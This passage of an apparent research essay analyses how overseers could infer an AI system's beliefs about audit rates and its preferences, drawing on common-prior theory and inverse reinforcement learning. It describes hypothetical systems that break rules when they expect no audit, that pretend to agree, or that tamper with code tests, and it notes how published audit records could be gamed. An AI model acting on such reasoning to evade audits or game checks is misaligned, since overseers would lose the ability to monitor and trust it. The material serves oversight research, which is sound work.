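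Both readings are hard to apply to AI systems. The earlier time for a neural network would be before training, when its weights are typically random and it has no beliefs about audits. A developer could also run a trained model without a piece of evidence, such as the log files, and treat its answer as its prior. This would be a real prior with respect to that evidence, but the overseer has no reason to share it, since the model and the overseer had already learned different things.

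Hédoin reports that Aumann replied in the same year, arguing that the earlier stage can be hypothetical because theories often reason about situations that never occur. Aumann considered a family of models of one situation that differ only in how much each player knows. He assumed, first, that players with the same information have the same probabilities and, second, that players who learn something update by Bayes' rule. He then proved that the players have a common prior. In the audit game, we would imagine the overseer without its schedule and the system without its log files. By the first condition, they would then have the same probabilities. By the second, their present beliefs are those shared probabilities updated on each side's own evidence.

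As Hédoin points out, the first condition is more or less the common prior assumption itself, so the proof will persuade only people who already accept it. Aumann also said there was no evidence, or even argument, that people could have different priors and common knowledge of the difference. Hédoin offers sports betting as a counterexample, which seems fair, although some people bet on their own team out of loyalty.

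Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, give a better answer to Gul. They accept that there may be no earlier stage, and find that having a common prior amounts to a property of the players' present beliefs, the absence of any commonly believed disagreement. This makes the assumption meaningful even for agents with no history.

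"Disagreement" needs a careful definition because some public differences in belief are harmless. If the overseer has read the audit schedule and the system has not, everyone can know that one of them is certain and the other isn't, but this is only a difference in information. Bonanno and Nehring therefore count only features of a belief that survive averaging, meaning that if two beliefs share the feature, any mixture of them has it too. Giving an audit a probability of 0.3 is such a feature. Being certain one way or the other doesn't qualify, because an even mixture of certainty that there will be an audit and certainty that there won't gives the audit a probability of 0.5.

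### The betting test

Bonanno and Nehring also show that, in a finite model, two agents lack a common prior exactly when there is a bet between them that each expects to make money on, and these expectations are common belief. Stephen Morris proved a version of this result in 1994, Dov Samet published another in 1998, and Yossi Feinberg published another in 2000.

The bold system, for example, is 95 per cent sure that its overseer is trusting, while the wary system is 90 per cent sure that its overseer is suspicious. The suspicious overseer is certain that it faces a bold system, and the trusting overseer is certain that it faces a wary one. The system and its overseer could bet on whether the overseer has judged the system correctly, for a stake too small to affect what either does.

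| | Suspicious overseer | Trusting overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Bold AI** | AI pays 1 | overseer pays 1 |
| **Wary AI** | overseer pays 1 | AI pays 1 |

The bold system expects to win 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, and the wary one expects to win 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Each type of overseer is certain of winning 1. Everyone wants the bet, and everyone can work out that everyone else does.

If the system and the overseer shared a prior, they could not both expect to gain from the bet whatever their types. Averaging the system's expected winnings over its types would give the expected payment from the overseer to the system under that prior. Averaging the overseer's expected winnings over its types would give the same number with the opposite sign, so the two averages can't both be positive.

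The proof of the converse is geometric. The priors that would give the system's types the beliefs they actually have form a convex set, because any weighted average of two such priors is another one. The priors that fit the overseer's types form another convex set. If the two sets overlap, any prior in the overlap is a common prior. If they don't, a flat surface separates them, and the numbers that describe this surface can serve as the payments in a bet that both sides want.

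The betting test can find differences that the agreement theorem misses. Bonanno and Nehring use an example of Gul's about rain, which works equally well for audits. The overseer knows whether it will audit. The system doesn't, and gives an audit a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. Whatever the overseer has decided, it thinks the system is equally likely to hold either value. All of this is common knowledge.

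These beliefs can't come from a common prior. If the system's probability of an audit is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.5 whether or not there is an audit, a common prior would make audits equally likely at either value, so the system would have the same probability in both cases. The agreement theorem doesn't apply, however, because neither side knows the other's probability of an audit. A contract with the following payments reveals the disagreement.

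| | System's probability is 0.4 | System's probability is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Overseer will audit** | 0 | 22 |
| **Overseer won't audit** | 20 | 2 |

The overseer thinks the two columns are equally likely, so it values the contract at 11 in either row. A system with a probability of 0.4 values it at 0.6 × 20 = 12, and one with a probability of 0.5 values it at 0.5 × 22 + 0.5 × 2 = 12. The overseer would be happy to sell the contract at 11.5, and either system would be happy to buy it.

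Passing the test does not justify every use of a common prior. Suppose the system is certain that its developer has stopped auditing and that everyone believes this. The overseer knows that audits continue and that the system is mistaken. There is no commonly believed disagreement, because the system thinks everybody agrees. The two technically have a common prior, which puts all its weight on the situation the system wrongly believes in. Bonanno and Nehring show that Aumann's conclusion about correlated equilibrium requires a stronger kind of common prior, which gives the real situation a positive probability. Such a prior requires that everything the agents are certain of is true, and that they commonly believe it is. The calculation that set p to 0.2 in the audit game therefore depends on a modest amount of accuracy as well as on rationality and agreement.

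An overseer who ran the test with real bets would face the problem Savage left open, because a prize may be worth more to the system in one state than in another. Suppose the system and the overseer both put the chance of an audit at 0.3, but resources are worth twice as much to the system if there is an audit. The overseer offers to sell, for 0.4 units, a ticket that pays 1 unit if there is an audit. The overseer expects to gain 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. The system expects to gain 0.3 × 2 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.08, so it accepts. Their bets would make them appear to disagree about the chance of an audit, even though they agree.

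### Asking about beliefs about beliefs

Overseers might ask the system what it believes, what it thinks they believe, what it thinks they think it believes, and so on. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, shows that the answers could tell them little about whether they and the system share a prior, even if every answer were honest.

In his example, someone owns an asset that is worth either 1 or 2. The owner assigns probability 2/3 to the lower value, and a potential buyer assigns it 1/3. The owner therefore values the asset at 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2 = 4/3, and the buyer values it at 5/3. All of this is common knowledge. Both would gain from a sale at 3/2, so by the betting test they have no common prior.

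Lipman then builds a model that has a common prior but matches the original through the first N levels of belief. It contains 2^N copies of each of the two original states, all equally likely. The owner's information groups two low copies with each high copy until the low copies run out, and the buyer's information groups two high copies with each low copy until the high copies run out. For N = 2 there are four low copies, L1 to L4, and four high copies, H1 to H4. Each person learns only which of their own groups contains the true state.

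| | Group | Value of the asset |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | L1, L2, H1 | 4/3 |
| **Owner** | L3, L4, H2 | 4/3 |
| **Owner** | H3, H4 | 2 |
| **Buyer** | L1, H1, H2 | 5/3 |
| **Buyer** | L2, H3, H4 | 5/3 |
| **Buyer** | L3, L4 | 1 |

Suppose the true state is L1. As before, the owner values the asset at 4/3 and the buyer values it at 5/3. The owner thinks the state is L1, L2 or H1, and the buyer's value is 5/3 in all three. The buyer thinks it is L1, H1 or H2, and the owner's value is 4/3 in all three. So each is still certain of the other's value.

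The difference first appears at the third level, so a questioner who stopped at the second would miss it. The owner assigns a probability of 1/3 to L2. In L2, the buyer would assign a probability of 2/3 to the state being H3 or H4, where the owner would know that the asset was worth 2. So the owner can't be certain that the buyer is certain that the owner's value is 4/3. With N = 10, the model has 1,024 copies of each state and the answers match through ten levels.

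The high value can represent an audit and the low value no audit. If a system gives an audit a probability of 1/3 and a regulator gives it 2/3, they might have different priors, or the same prior and different evidence. Both explanations will fit the answers however many levels of questions the overseers ask.

Lipman proves that this holds in every finite model, with one exception. Questions about finitely many levels can reveal that two agents' priors have different supports, meaning that they give positive probability to different sets of states. The wary system, for instance, thinks it 90 per cent likely that its overseer is certain the system is bold, and so has ruled out the truth. No common prior allows this, and the overseers could discover it by asking the system a single question about what it thinks they believe.

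If each type of overseer is only 99 per cent sure of its view, the types still have no common prior. But every type now gives some probability to every possibility, so no finite list of questions can prove that a common prior is missing.

According to Lipman, if a result about a particular situation needs a common prior, it must depend on infinitely many levels of belief. A language model can answer questions about a few levels, but even an honest one may have no settled beliefs at the tenth. If its beliefs stop at some level, there may be no fact about whether it shares a prior with its overseers.

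The difference between the two explanations can matter. Lipman warns that situations whose beliefs match to a high level can still lead to very different behaviour. In the earlier audit game, for example, a doubt about the overseer's payoffs a hundred levels up determined whether the system expected an audit.

### How rare common priors are

Lipman's theorem implies that, for any situation and any number of levels, there is another situation with a common prior whose beliefs are as close as we like to the original ones at all of those levels. By another measure, common priors are extremely rare. Yaw Nyarko proved that if we fix a finite set of types for each player and vary their probabilities, the beliefs that come from a common prior have measure zero, so someone who picked the probabilities at random would get such beliefs with probability zero.

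A bold or wary system can meet a suspicious or trusting overseer, which makes four possible meetings. A common prior assigns each meeting a probability, and because the four probabilities must add up to 1, only three can be chosen freely. Without a common prior, each of the four types can hold any belief about which type it is meeting, which gives four free numbers. The beliefs that fit a common prior therefore take up no volume in the space of possible beliefs, like a surface inside a solid block.

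The missing degree of freedom corresponds to an equation that the beliefs must satisfy if they come from a common prior. The wary system gives odds of 9 to 1 that the overseer is suspicious and the bold system gives odds of 1 to 19, so the wary system's odds are 171 times as high. Under a common prior, the suspicious overseer's odds that the system is wary would also have to be 171 times the trusting overseer's. But if the suspicious overseer is 99 per cent sure that the system is bold, and the trusting overseer is 99 per cent sure that it is wary, their odds that it is wary are 1 to 99 and 99 to 1. The ratio is then 1/9,801 instead of 171, so these beliefs cannot come from a common prior.

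Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, show that whether such equations arise depends on which states each agent can tell apart. In the earlier example with four tasks, the system learns only which half its task is in, and the regulator learns only whether it is task 4. Neither can tell task 1 from task 2, so each has a view about how likely one is compared with the other. If the system thinks they are equally likely and the regulator thinks task 1 is twice as likely as task 2, no common prior fits.

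Now suppose the regulator also recognises task 1. The system has beliefs about how likely task 1 is relative to task 2, and task 3 relative to task 4, while the regulator has beliefs only about task 2 relative to task 3. Their beliefs cannot conflict. For example, the system might think task 1 twice as likely as task 2 and task 3 three times as likely as task 4, while the regulator thinks tasks 2 and 3 equally likely. Prior probabilities of 6/13, 3/13, 3/13 and 1/13 fit all these beliefs, and we could find a prior for any other such beliefs in the same way.

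Hellman and Samet call information of this sort tight. Roughly, it means that if either agent could distinguish any more states, the two would have more common knowledge. For two agents in a finite model whose states are all linked by what the agents can't tell apart, the information is tight if the number of groups of states that one agent can distinguish, plus the number that the other can, is one more than the number of states. In the first version of the example the total is 2 + 2 = 4, one short of the required 5, and in the second it is 2 + 3 = 5. When the information is tight, every set of beliefs has a common prior. When it isn't, sets of beliefs with a common prior are rare, and an arbitrarily small change to any of them can leave the agents without one.

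In the usual models of games, any type of system might meet any type of overseer. If each side has at least two types, the information is never tight.

These results don't conflict with Lipman's, because he can add as many states as he likes, while Nyarko and Hellman and Samet keep the states fixed and vary only the probabilities. But neither result shows how likely real agents are to share a prior. Two clocks set at random would almost never show exactly the same time, yet most clocks in a town agree closely because people set them by the same signal. The rarity results show that a common prior needs a similar explanation, so overseers who assume one should be able to say what brought the system's probabilities into line with theirs.

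### Whether shared evidence is enough

Shared evidence can bring people with different priors to similar forecasts. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that two people who observe the same ever-growing record will come to make nearly identical forecasts about the rest of it, provided that neither gives probability zero to anything about the record that the other thinks possible. Their priors can otherwise be very different.

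Suppose two AI systems watch which tasks the overseers audit. Each thinks the overseers audit every task with the same unknown probability. Their priors for this rate are Beta distributions, which are convenient because they behave like imaginary past observations. A system with the prior Beta(a, b) predicts as if it had already seen a audited tasks and b unaudited ones. After k audits in n tasks, its probability that the next task is audited is

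(a + k) / (a + b + n).

One system starts with Beta(1, 1) and the other, which expects very few audits, with Beta(1, 99).

| Evidence | System with Beta(1, 1) | System with Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 20 audits in 100 tasks | 0.206 | 0.105 |
| 200 audits in 1,000 tasks | 0.201 | 0.183 |

The gap shrinks from 0.49 to about 0.02, as the theorem leads us to expect. But in the audit game a system violates when p is below 0.2, so after 1,000 tasks the first system still complies and the second still violates. If the overseers audit exactly a fifth of the tasks, this never changes, because the first system's estimate approaches 0.2 from above and the second's from below.

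Auditing at a rate clearly above the threshold solves this problem. If the overseers audit a quarter of the tasks, the second system's estimate reaches 0.2 after 380 tasks, because (1 + 95)/(100 + 380) = 0.2. Overseers who know roughly how much evidence it might take to shift a system's prior could use this calculation to decide how many audits to let the system see. Its beliefs only need to end up on the right side of the threshold, even if they don't exactly match the overseers' beliefs.

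A system can fail the condition about probability zero even if it regards no finite record as impossible. A system that is certain the audit rate is at most 10 per cent will never estimate it at more than 10 per cent, however many audits it sees. A system that is certain the rate is exactly 5 per cent, with each task independent of the others, won't change its estimate at all. It will treat even a thousand audits in a row as an extremely unlikely coincidence. It gives probability zero to any long-run audit rate other than 5 per cent, and this is enough to prevent agreement.

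The theorem also covers only what the agents eventually observe. Suppose two systems never find out which tasks are audited, but do see when a process copies their log files. One has the beliefs from the original log file example, including a prior of 0.1 for an audit. The other thinks that half of tasks are audited, and that copying occurs in 60 per cent of audited tasks and 12 per cent of the others. Both expect to see copying in 36 per cent of tasks. If that is what they see, neither has reason to change its mind, and they will disagree about audits forever. When the process copies their files, the first system gives an audit a probability of 0.25 and the second gives it about 0.83.

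AI systems will often lack the evidence they would need. Overseers may keep audits secret so that systems can't predict them. A system without memory of earlier tasks can't keep a record of past audits, and its training data may contain little about how its developer audits, or may describe an old policy. A system that always complies will never learn of an audit if overseers reveal audits only when they catch a violation.

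Publishing audit records would fix some of this, but it would also make audits easier to game. Developers could instead publish the overall audit rate and hide which tasks they will audit. If the system believes the published rate, it gets the right evidence about p without learning when it could safely commit a violation.

### Reaching agreement without a common prior

If a common prior is hard to justify, people and AI systems might still reach agreement by talking. In a model Aran Nayebi analysed in 2025, a group that can include both people and AI systems exchanges messages until its members' expectations about a list of objectives are nearly equal. The members need not share a prior at the start. Nayebi found that even fully rational agents with unlimited computing power may need time proportional to the number of situations the objectives cover. This number is astronomically large for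 tasks as varied as those people give to language models.

There are very few possible situations to consider when the only question is whether an audit will happen, so time is not an obstacle to agreement. But a system with a stake in the answer could still pretend to agree.

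## Inferring preferences when beliefs are unknown

If an AI system and its overseer shared a prior, the overseer could calculate p, the probability the system assigns to an audit, once it knew what the system gains by violating a rule and what it loses when an audit catches it. The system may misreport these gains and losses, so a natural approach is to infer them from its behaviour. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with behaviour and searches for the reward function, which assigns numbers to outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

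### From behaviour to reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the basic method in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They describe the agent's situation as a set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and transition probabilities give the chance that the action leads to each possible next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method has five steps:

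1. Record the agent's policy, meaning the action it takes in each state.
2. Supply the transition probabilities.
3. Assume that the policy is optimal, so that no other policy would bring more reward in the long run.
4. Find every reward function for which this assumption holds.
5. Choose one of them.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition for the fourth step. If we label the actions so that the agent always takes action 1, its policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

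(P₁ − Pₐ)(Id − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the rewards of the states, P₁ and Pₐ are the transition probability tables for the two actions, and Id is the identity matrix. The product (Id − γP₁)⁻¹R converts the rewards into long-run values of the states. The condition therefore requires action 1 to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the other action leads to.

Suppose the system plays the audit game over and over. Each task ends in compliance, an unaudited violation or an audited violation, with rewards R_C, R_N and R_A, and then the next task begins. The next task is worth the same in all three cases, so it drops out of the comparison. Complying is optimal exactly when

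R_C ≥ (1 − p)R_N + pR_A.

Suppose a system gets 0 from complying, gains g from an unaudited violation and loses l from an audited one. If it maximizes expected utility and believes the probability of an audit is p, it complies only when l ≥ g(1 − p)/p. If an overseer sets p to 0.2 and such a system complies, the overseer can conclude that the system's loss from an audited violation is at least four times its gain from an unaudited one.

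A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the condition, because every policy is then optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. To choose among the possible rewards, Ng and Russell suggested two rules of thumb for the fifth step. One is to cap the size of the rewards and choose those that make the observed action better than the next best one by the largest margin. The other is to prefer small rewards, with zeros for most states.

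In the audit game, these rules give a reassuring answer whatever the truth is. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, the margin is largest when R_C is 1 and both R_N and R_A are −1. The overseer would conclude that the system likes complying and dislikes violating, whether or not it is audited. Adding a moderate preference for small rewards can make the answer stranger. If p is 0.2 and each unit of reward counts 0.5 against a candidate, the best choice is R_C = 1, R_N = −1 and R_A = 0, which describes a system that minds violations only when nobody audits them. The rules would give the same description of a system that complied only to avoid getting caught.

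This may do little harm when the aim is to copy an expert's skill, one of the uses Ng and Russell propose. But overseers want to know *why* the system complies.

### Beliefs go in at the start

The overseer had to supply p in the second step, before inferring anything, so the method can't be used to discover p. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) points out that most algorithms of this kind assume that the agent's picture of how the world works is correct. An overseer who followed them would set p to the actual audit rate and treat it as the system's belief.

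Mistakes about beliefs then lead to mistakes about preferences. In the earlier case, the system violates because it thinks overseers audit 5 per cent of tasks, though they audit 25 per cent. The overseers would conclude that its loss is at most three times its gain, when it is really four times.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose overseers audit 5 per cent of tasks, but the system expects audits 90 per cent of the time. It gains 1 from a violation that isn't audited and loses 0.2 from one that is. Violating is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08 to it, so it complies. Overseers who assume the system expects a 5 per cent audit rate conclude that the loss is at least 19 times the gain, when it is a fifth of the gain. They might then publish their true audit rate, confident that such a cautious system will go on complying. If the system believed them, violating would be worth 0.95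 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.94, and it would start violating.

Reddy and colleagues found the same kind of failure in a simulated navigation task. The simulated users planned sensibly but had a wrong idea of what their actions did, and a standard algorithm that assumed their beliefs were correct failed to recover what they wanted.

### Many rewards fit one policy

Even if the overseer knows p, preferences can still be ambiguous. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how ambiguous they are given unlimited data of different kinds. An optimal policy reveals only which actions are best, so any reward function that makes the same actions best will fit.

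An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more than one that doesn't. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses an action more often the greater its advantage over the alternatives. If p is 0.3, the gain 1 and the loss 4, violating is worth 0.5 less than complying. With a moderate amount of noise (an inverse temperature of 1), the system complies 62 per cent of the time. An overseer who knows how noisy the system is can infer the difference of 0.5 from that compliance rate, whereas perfectly consistent compliance would have shown only that complying was worth at least as much as violating.

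This is still one number, but the gain and the loss are two numbers. Skalse and colleagues prove that two ways of changing the reward leave a Boltzmann-rational policy unchanged, and that every reward function that fits the policy can be reached from any other by combining these changes.

In **potential shaping**, the reward for each step from state s to state s′ changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ can be any function of the states that is zero where the process ends. These changes cancel out over time. For example, if γ is 0.9, a reward function could subtract 9 units when the system violates a rule and add 10 units one step later. The later 10 units are worth 9 at the time of the choice, so the two changes together don't affect what the system does. Behaviour therefore can't show whether a system dislikes the violation and enjoys the relief afterwards, or is indifferent to both.

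The other change, **S′-redistribution**, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. In the audit game, this means changing the gain and the loss together. Unlike the systems in the earlier rescaling argument, those in the following table all have the same p. They all behave identically when p is 0.3.

| Gain if not audited | Loss if audited | Value of violating at p = 0.3 | Value of violating at p = 0.1 |
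|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1.67 | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| 15.25 | 37.25 | −0.5 | 10 |

If the audit rate falls to 10 per cent and every system knows it, the first usually violates, the second still complies more often than not, and the third almost always violates. By choosing other gains and losses, we could put any number in the last column without changing the third column. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward function that fits all the behaviour in one can give an action any expected reward in the other. So overseers who infer a system's preferences under frequent audits have no guarantee about what it will do when they audit less.

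The theorem requires that rewards can depend on an action's result as well as on the action itself. If rewards depended only on the action, this ambiguity would disappear. But overseers can hardly assume that here, because whether an audit catches a violation is one such result.

Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments. In the audit game, two would be enough. If the overseer finds that violating is worth −0.5 at one audit rate, where the system thinks the probability of an audit is 0.3, and 0.5 at another, where it thinks the probability is 0.1, the gain must be 1 and the loss 4. But this calculation uses the system's beliefs about the audit rates, and overseers control only the rates themselves.

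### Preferences or bad planning

So far we have assumed that the system is optimal or nearly so, but people often are not. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what behaviour reveals about an agent whose rationality is unknown. The paper is about AI systems that try to learn human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent.

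They describe an agent by a reward function R, which gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1, and a planner f, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything that affects how the agent acts on what it wants, including skill, biases and false beliefs. In the audit game, p is part of the planner. An observer who knows the agent's whole policy π, and so can predict everything it will do, looks for pairs of a planner and a reward function for which f(R) = π.

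Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no preferences.

This could lead a helper who tries to act on the agent's behalf to serve the agent badly. The regret of a policy is how much less reward it brings than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function for which the policy's regret is at least half of the greatest regret possible. The helper can't rule out that the agent has this reward function.

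Computer scientists call results like this no-free-lunch theorems, and usually get round them by assuming that simple explanations are more likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that this doesn't work here. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and give three pairs that are very simple but absurd. For a system that always complies, the pairs are as follows.

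| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The system wants nothing |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for complying, 0 for violating | The system wants exactly what it does |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for complying, 0 for violating | The system wants to violate and always gets it wrong |

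The three pairs in the table are all close to the simplest that fit the behaviour. Applying a pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs, so none of them is much more complex than the policy. This argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program.

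A similar trick reverses the sign of the reward in any explanation. Suppose the system actually maximises a certain reward. We can negate that reward and have the planner minimise it instead. The two explanations predict the same behaviour and are about equally simple, so an overseer can't use simplicity to tell whether a system is good at pursuing a goal or equally bad at avoiding it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation of a human being is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers influence what someone will pay for chocolate, and why they have less influence on what that person will pay for wine. They support the conjecture with evidence that judgements about rationality vary between cultures, between people and even within one person. It is less clear that the conjecture holds for AI systems.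 The sensible explanation of a system that planned well and had a simple goal might be about as short as the absurd ones. Even then, neither kind of explanation would be simpler, so an overseer would need some other reason to prefer the sensible one.

One objection is that people infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour, and they hope that a few would be enough to infer preferences. Overseers who use the same assumptions to interpret an AI system would need some reason to think that the assumptions also hold for that system.

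Another approach is to treat apparent irrationality as the best use of limited computing power in the environment where the agent developed. Armstrong and Mindermann object that, for people, this would mean assuming that human goals are roughly evolution's goals, which they are not. For an AI system, the equivalent assumption is that it pursues whatever its training rewarded. Developers at least know what that was, but an overseer who worries about hidden goals can't assume that the system adopted the intended ones.

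Assuming that the system is rational rules out the first and third pairs in the table, but not the second, which describes a system that simply likes complying. It also leaves a separate planner for every value of p, each with its own range of gains and losses that would explain the same behaviour.

### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

Some researchers try to infer an agent's beliefs and preferences at the same time. In 2011, Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed one such model, which they called a Bayesian theory of mind. An observer using such a model starts with prior probabilities for combinations of beliefs and preferences, assumes that the agent plans more or less rationally, and updates on what the agent does.

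*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) adds a systematic bias. Its agents walk around a map looking for somewhere to eat. An agent may be wrong about which places are open, and it may give too much weight to immediate pleasures. For example, it may set out for a vegetarian café but give in to temptation when it passes a doughnut shop. The observer uses a model to infer the agent's utilities, its beliefs, how strongly it discounts the future, whether it foresees its own temptations, and how noisy its choices are.

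An agent's behaviour often has several explanations. In one example, an agent takes a long route to a vegetarian café and passes a noodle shop that is closed. It may have chosen that route to avoid the doughnuts on the shorter one, or it may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. If it knew the shop was closed, its route reveals nothing about how much it likes noodles. Similarly, if an AI system is certain there will be no audit, its behaviour reveals nothing about how much it would mind one.

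In another case, Evans and colleagues showed the model three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, because temptation could explain the doughnuts. A version that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54 per cent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. This result is compatible with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people reason as the model does. The comparison also cannot show whether the model's inference or the human judgement is correct.

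The model reaches definite probabilities because Evans and colleagues specify the family of possible agents in advance and treat every value within certain limits as equally likely. The choice of limits can strongly affect the result. Suppose an overseer thinks p is either 0.1 or 0.5, the gain is 1, and the loss is either 2 or 12, with all four combinations equally likely. A system with p = 0.1 complies only if the loss is at least 9, while one with p = 0.5 complies if it is at least 1. Compliance is consistent with three of the four combinations, and p = 0.5 in two of them, so after seeing the system comply, the overseer gives p = 0.5 a probability of 2/3. If the overseer had started with losses of 2 or 4 instead, compliance would have proved that p was 0.5. Observing more compliance would not change the answer in either case.

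Reddy and colleagues instead learn the beliefs first. They observe people performing tasks whose rewards are known, and find which beliefs about how the controls work would make their actions closest to optimal. They can then use these beliefs to infer what someone wants in a new task.

This works much better with several tasks than with one. With only one goal, an observer can explain any action by supposing the person thinks it leads straight to that goal. With many goals, the same beliefs have to explain actions aimed at different goals. Reddy and colleagues also try assuming that people expect only results that some available action could actually produce.

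In a test of the method, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with nine possible landing sites. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that they were playing as if the game were slower than it was. The computer then replaced each command with one that would do what the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed more often and went from 18 actions a minute to 84. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

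This suggests that the method learned something about the players' beliefs, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows what the players believed. The assistance also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might have helped the players regardless of their beliefs. The simulations are more convincing because Reddy and colleagues chose the simulated users' beliefs and could check that the method recovered them.

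They also tried inferring beliefs and rewards at the same time. This did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis as an explanation.

To copy this approach, overseers would need some tasks in which they already knew what the AI system wanted. Suppose they know the gain is 1 and the loss is 4 in some tasks and 2 in others. If the system complies when the loss is 4 and violates when it is 2, then p is between 0.2 and 1/3. This assumes that p is the same in both kinds of task. A system might reasonably think that overseers audit more often when penalties are higher, and then no single value of p would explain its choices.

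*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) restricts beliefs differently, by assuming that the agent knows the basic structure of its task but not the exact numbers. Its tests use simulated agents that try to catch fireflies in a virtual world. In the audit game, the equivalent would be a system that knows audits happen and what they do, but not how often they happen. This assumption is plausible for a system that has read its developer's policies, but it would exclude a system that thinks the rule itself is part of a test.

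### Reading values from feedback

Developers of language models already infer rewards from behaviour on a large scale, usually from human behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they estimate what people value from evaluators' judgements of a model's output. Lang and Forré (2025) argue in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that these estimates go wrong when evaluators misunderstand what the AI did. In a well-known case, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because they thought the hand had grasped it.

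Lang and Forré propose modeling the evaluator's beliefs. They assume that the evaluator cares about certain features of what the AI did, and that the feedback is calculated by multiplying the value of each feature by how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, then adding the results. If developers know that the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can attribute the approval to grasping and reward that from then on.

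Even knowing an evaluator's beliefs exactly may not be enough to infer their preferences. Suppose an evaluator of computer code cares about whether the code passes its tests and whether the AI tampered with them. If the evaluator never sees anything that raises suspicion of tampering, their feedback does not show how bad they consider it. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs are varied enough to cover, in a precise mathematical sense, every combination of features that can occur.

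The same reasoning should apply with the roles reversed, when overseers try to infer an AI system's preferences from its choices. They would need to know what the system believes about them, and those beliefs would have to vary, because a system that is always certain it will be audited never shows what it would do without an audit. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could help represent human beliefs, since nobody can write those beliefs down exactly, but their work is theoretical and leaves testing this to others.

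The medical diagnosis research mentioned earlier also starts with a language model's beliefs, by asking it for probabilities, and then estimates its preferences.

### Two reasons to comply

*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) gives an example of two agents who behave identically for different reasons until the difference matters. The example uses the ultimatum game, in which a Proposer offers a Responder a share of a pot of money. If the Responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A Responder who cared only about money and expected no further dealings would accept any positive offer, but in experiments people often reject offers they consider unfair.

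They may dislike unfairness for its own sake. They may also expect to meet the Proposer again, and reject a bad offer to get better ones later. Clifton represents the dislike by F and the expected future benefit of rejecting by I. Offers below 0.4 count as unfair. Accepting an unfair offer is worth s − F, and rejecting it is worth I, so the Responder accepts if

s > F + I.

Which offers a Responder rejects depends only on the sum of F and I. A Responder with F = 0.15 and I = 0.05 and one with F = 0.05 and I = 0.15 both reject every offer below 0.2, so an observer could not tell which was which even after watching a million rounds.

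Now suppose everyone knows that the next round is the last. The future benefit disappears, so the first Responder rejects offers below 0.15 and the second rejects only those below 0.05. A Proposer that thinks the second kind is 90 per cent likely expects 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 from offering just over 0.05 and 0.85 from offering just over 0.15, so it makes the lower offer. If the Responder is of the first kind, it rejects the offer and both get nothing. This bad outcome requires a fairly extreme prior, since the Proposer would make the higher offer if the probability were below about 89 per cent. Clifton acknowledges tilting the example towards this outcome. But data from earlier rounds would not have changed the Proposer's prior, whatever it was.

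For an AI system that complies, F would be a dislike of violating, and I would be what it expects to lose by getting caught. In the audit game, a system that gets caught loses the gain of 1 and receives a penalty of 4, so I is 5p. Violating is then worth 1 − F − 5p. The table compares two systems, one principled and one cautious.

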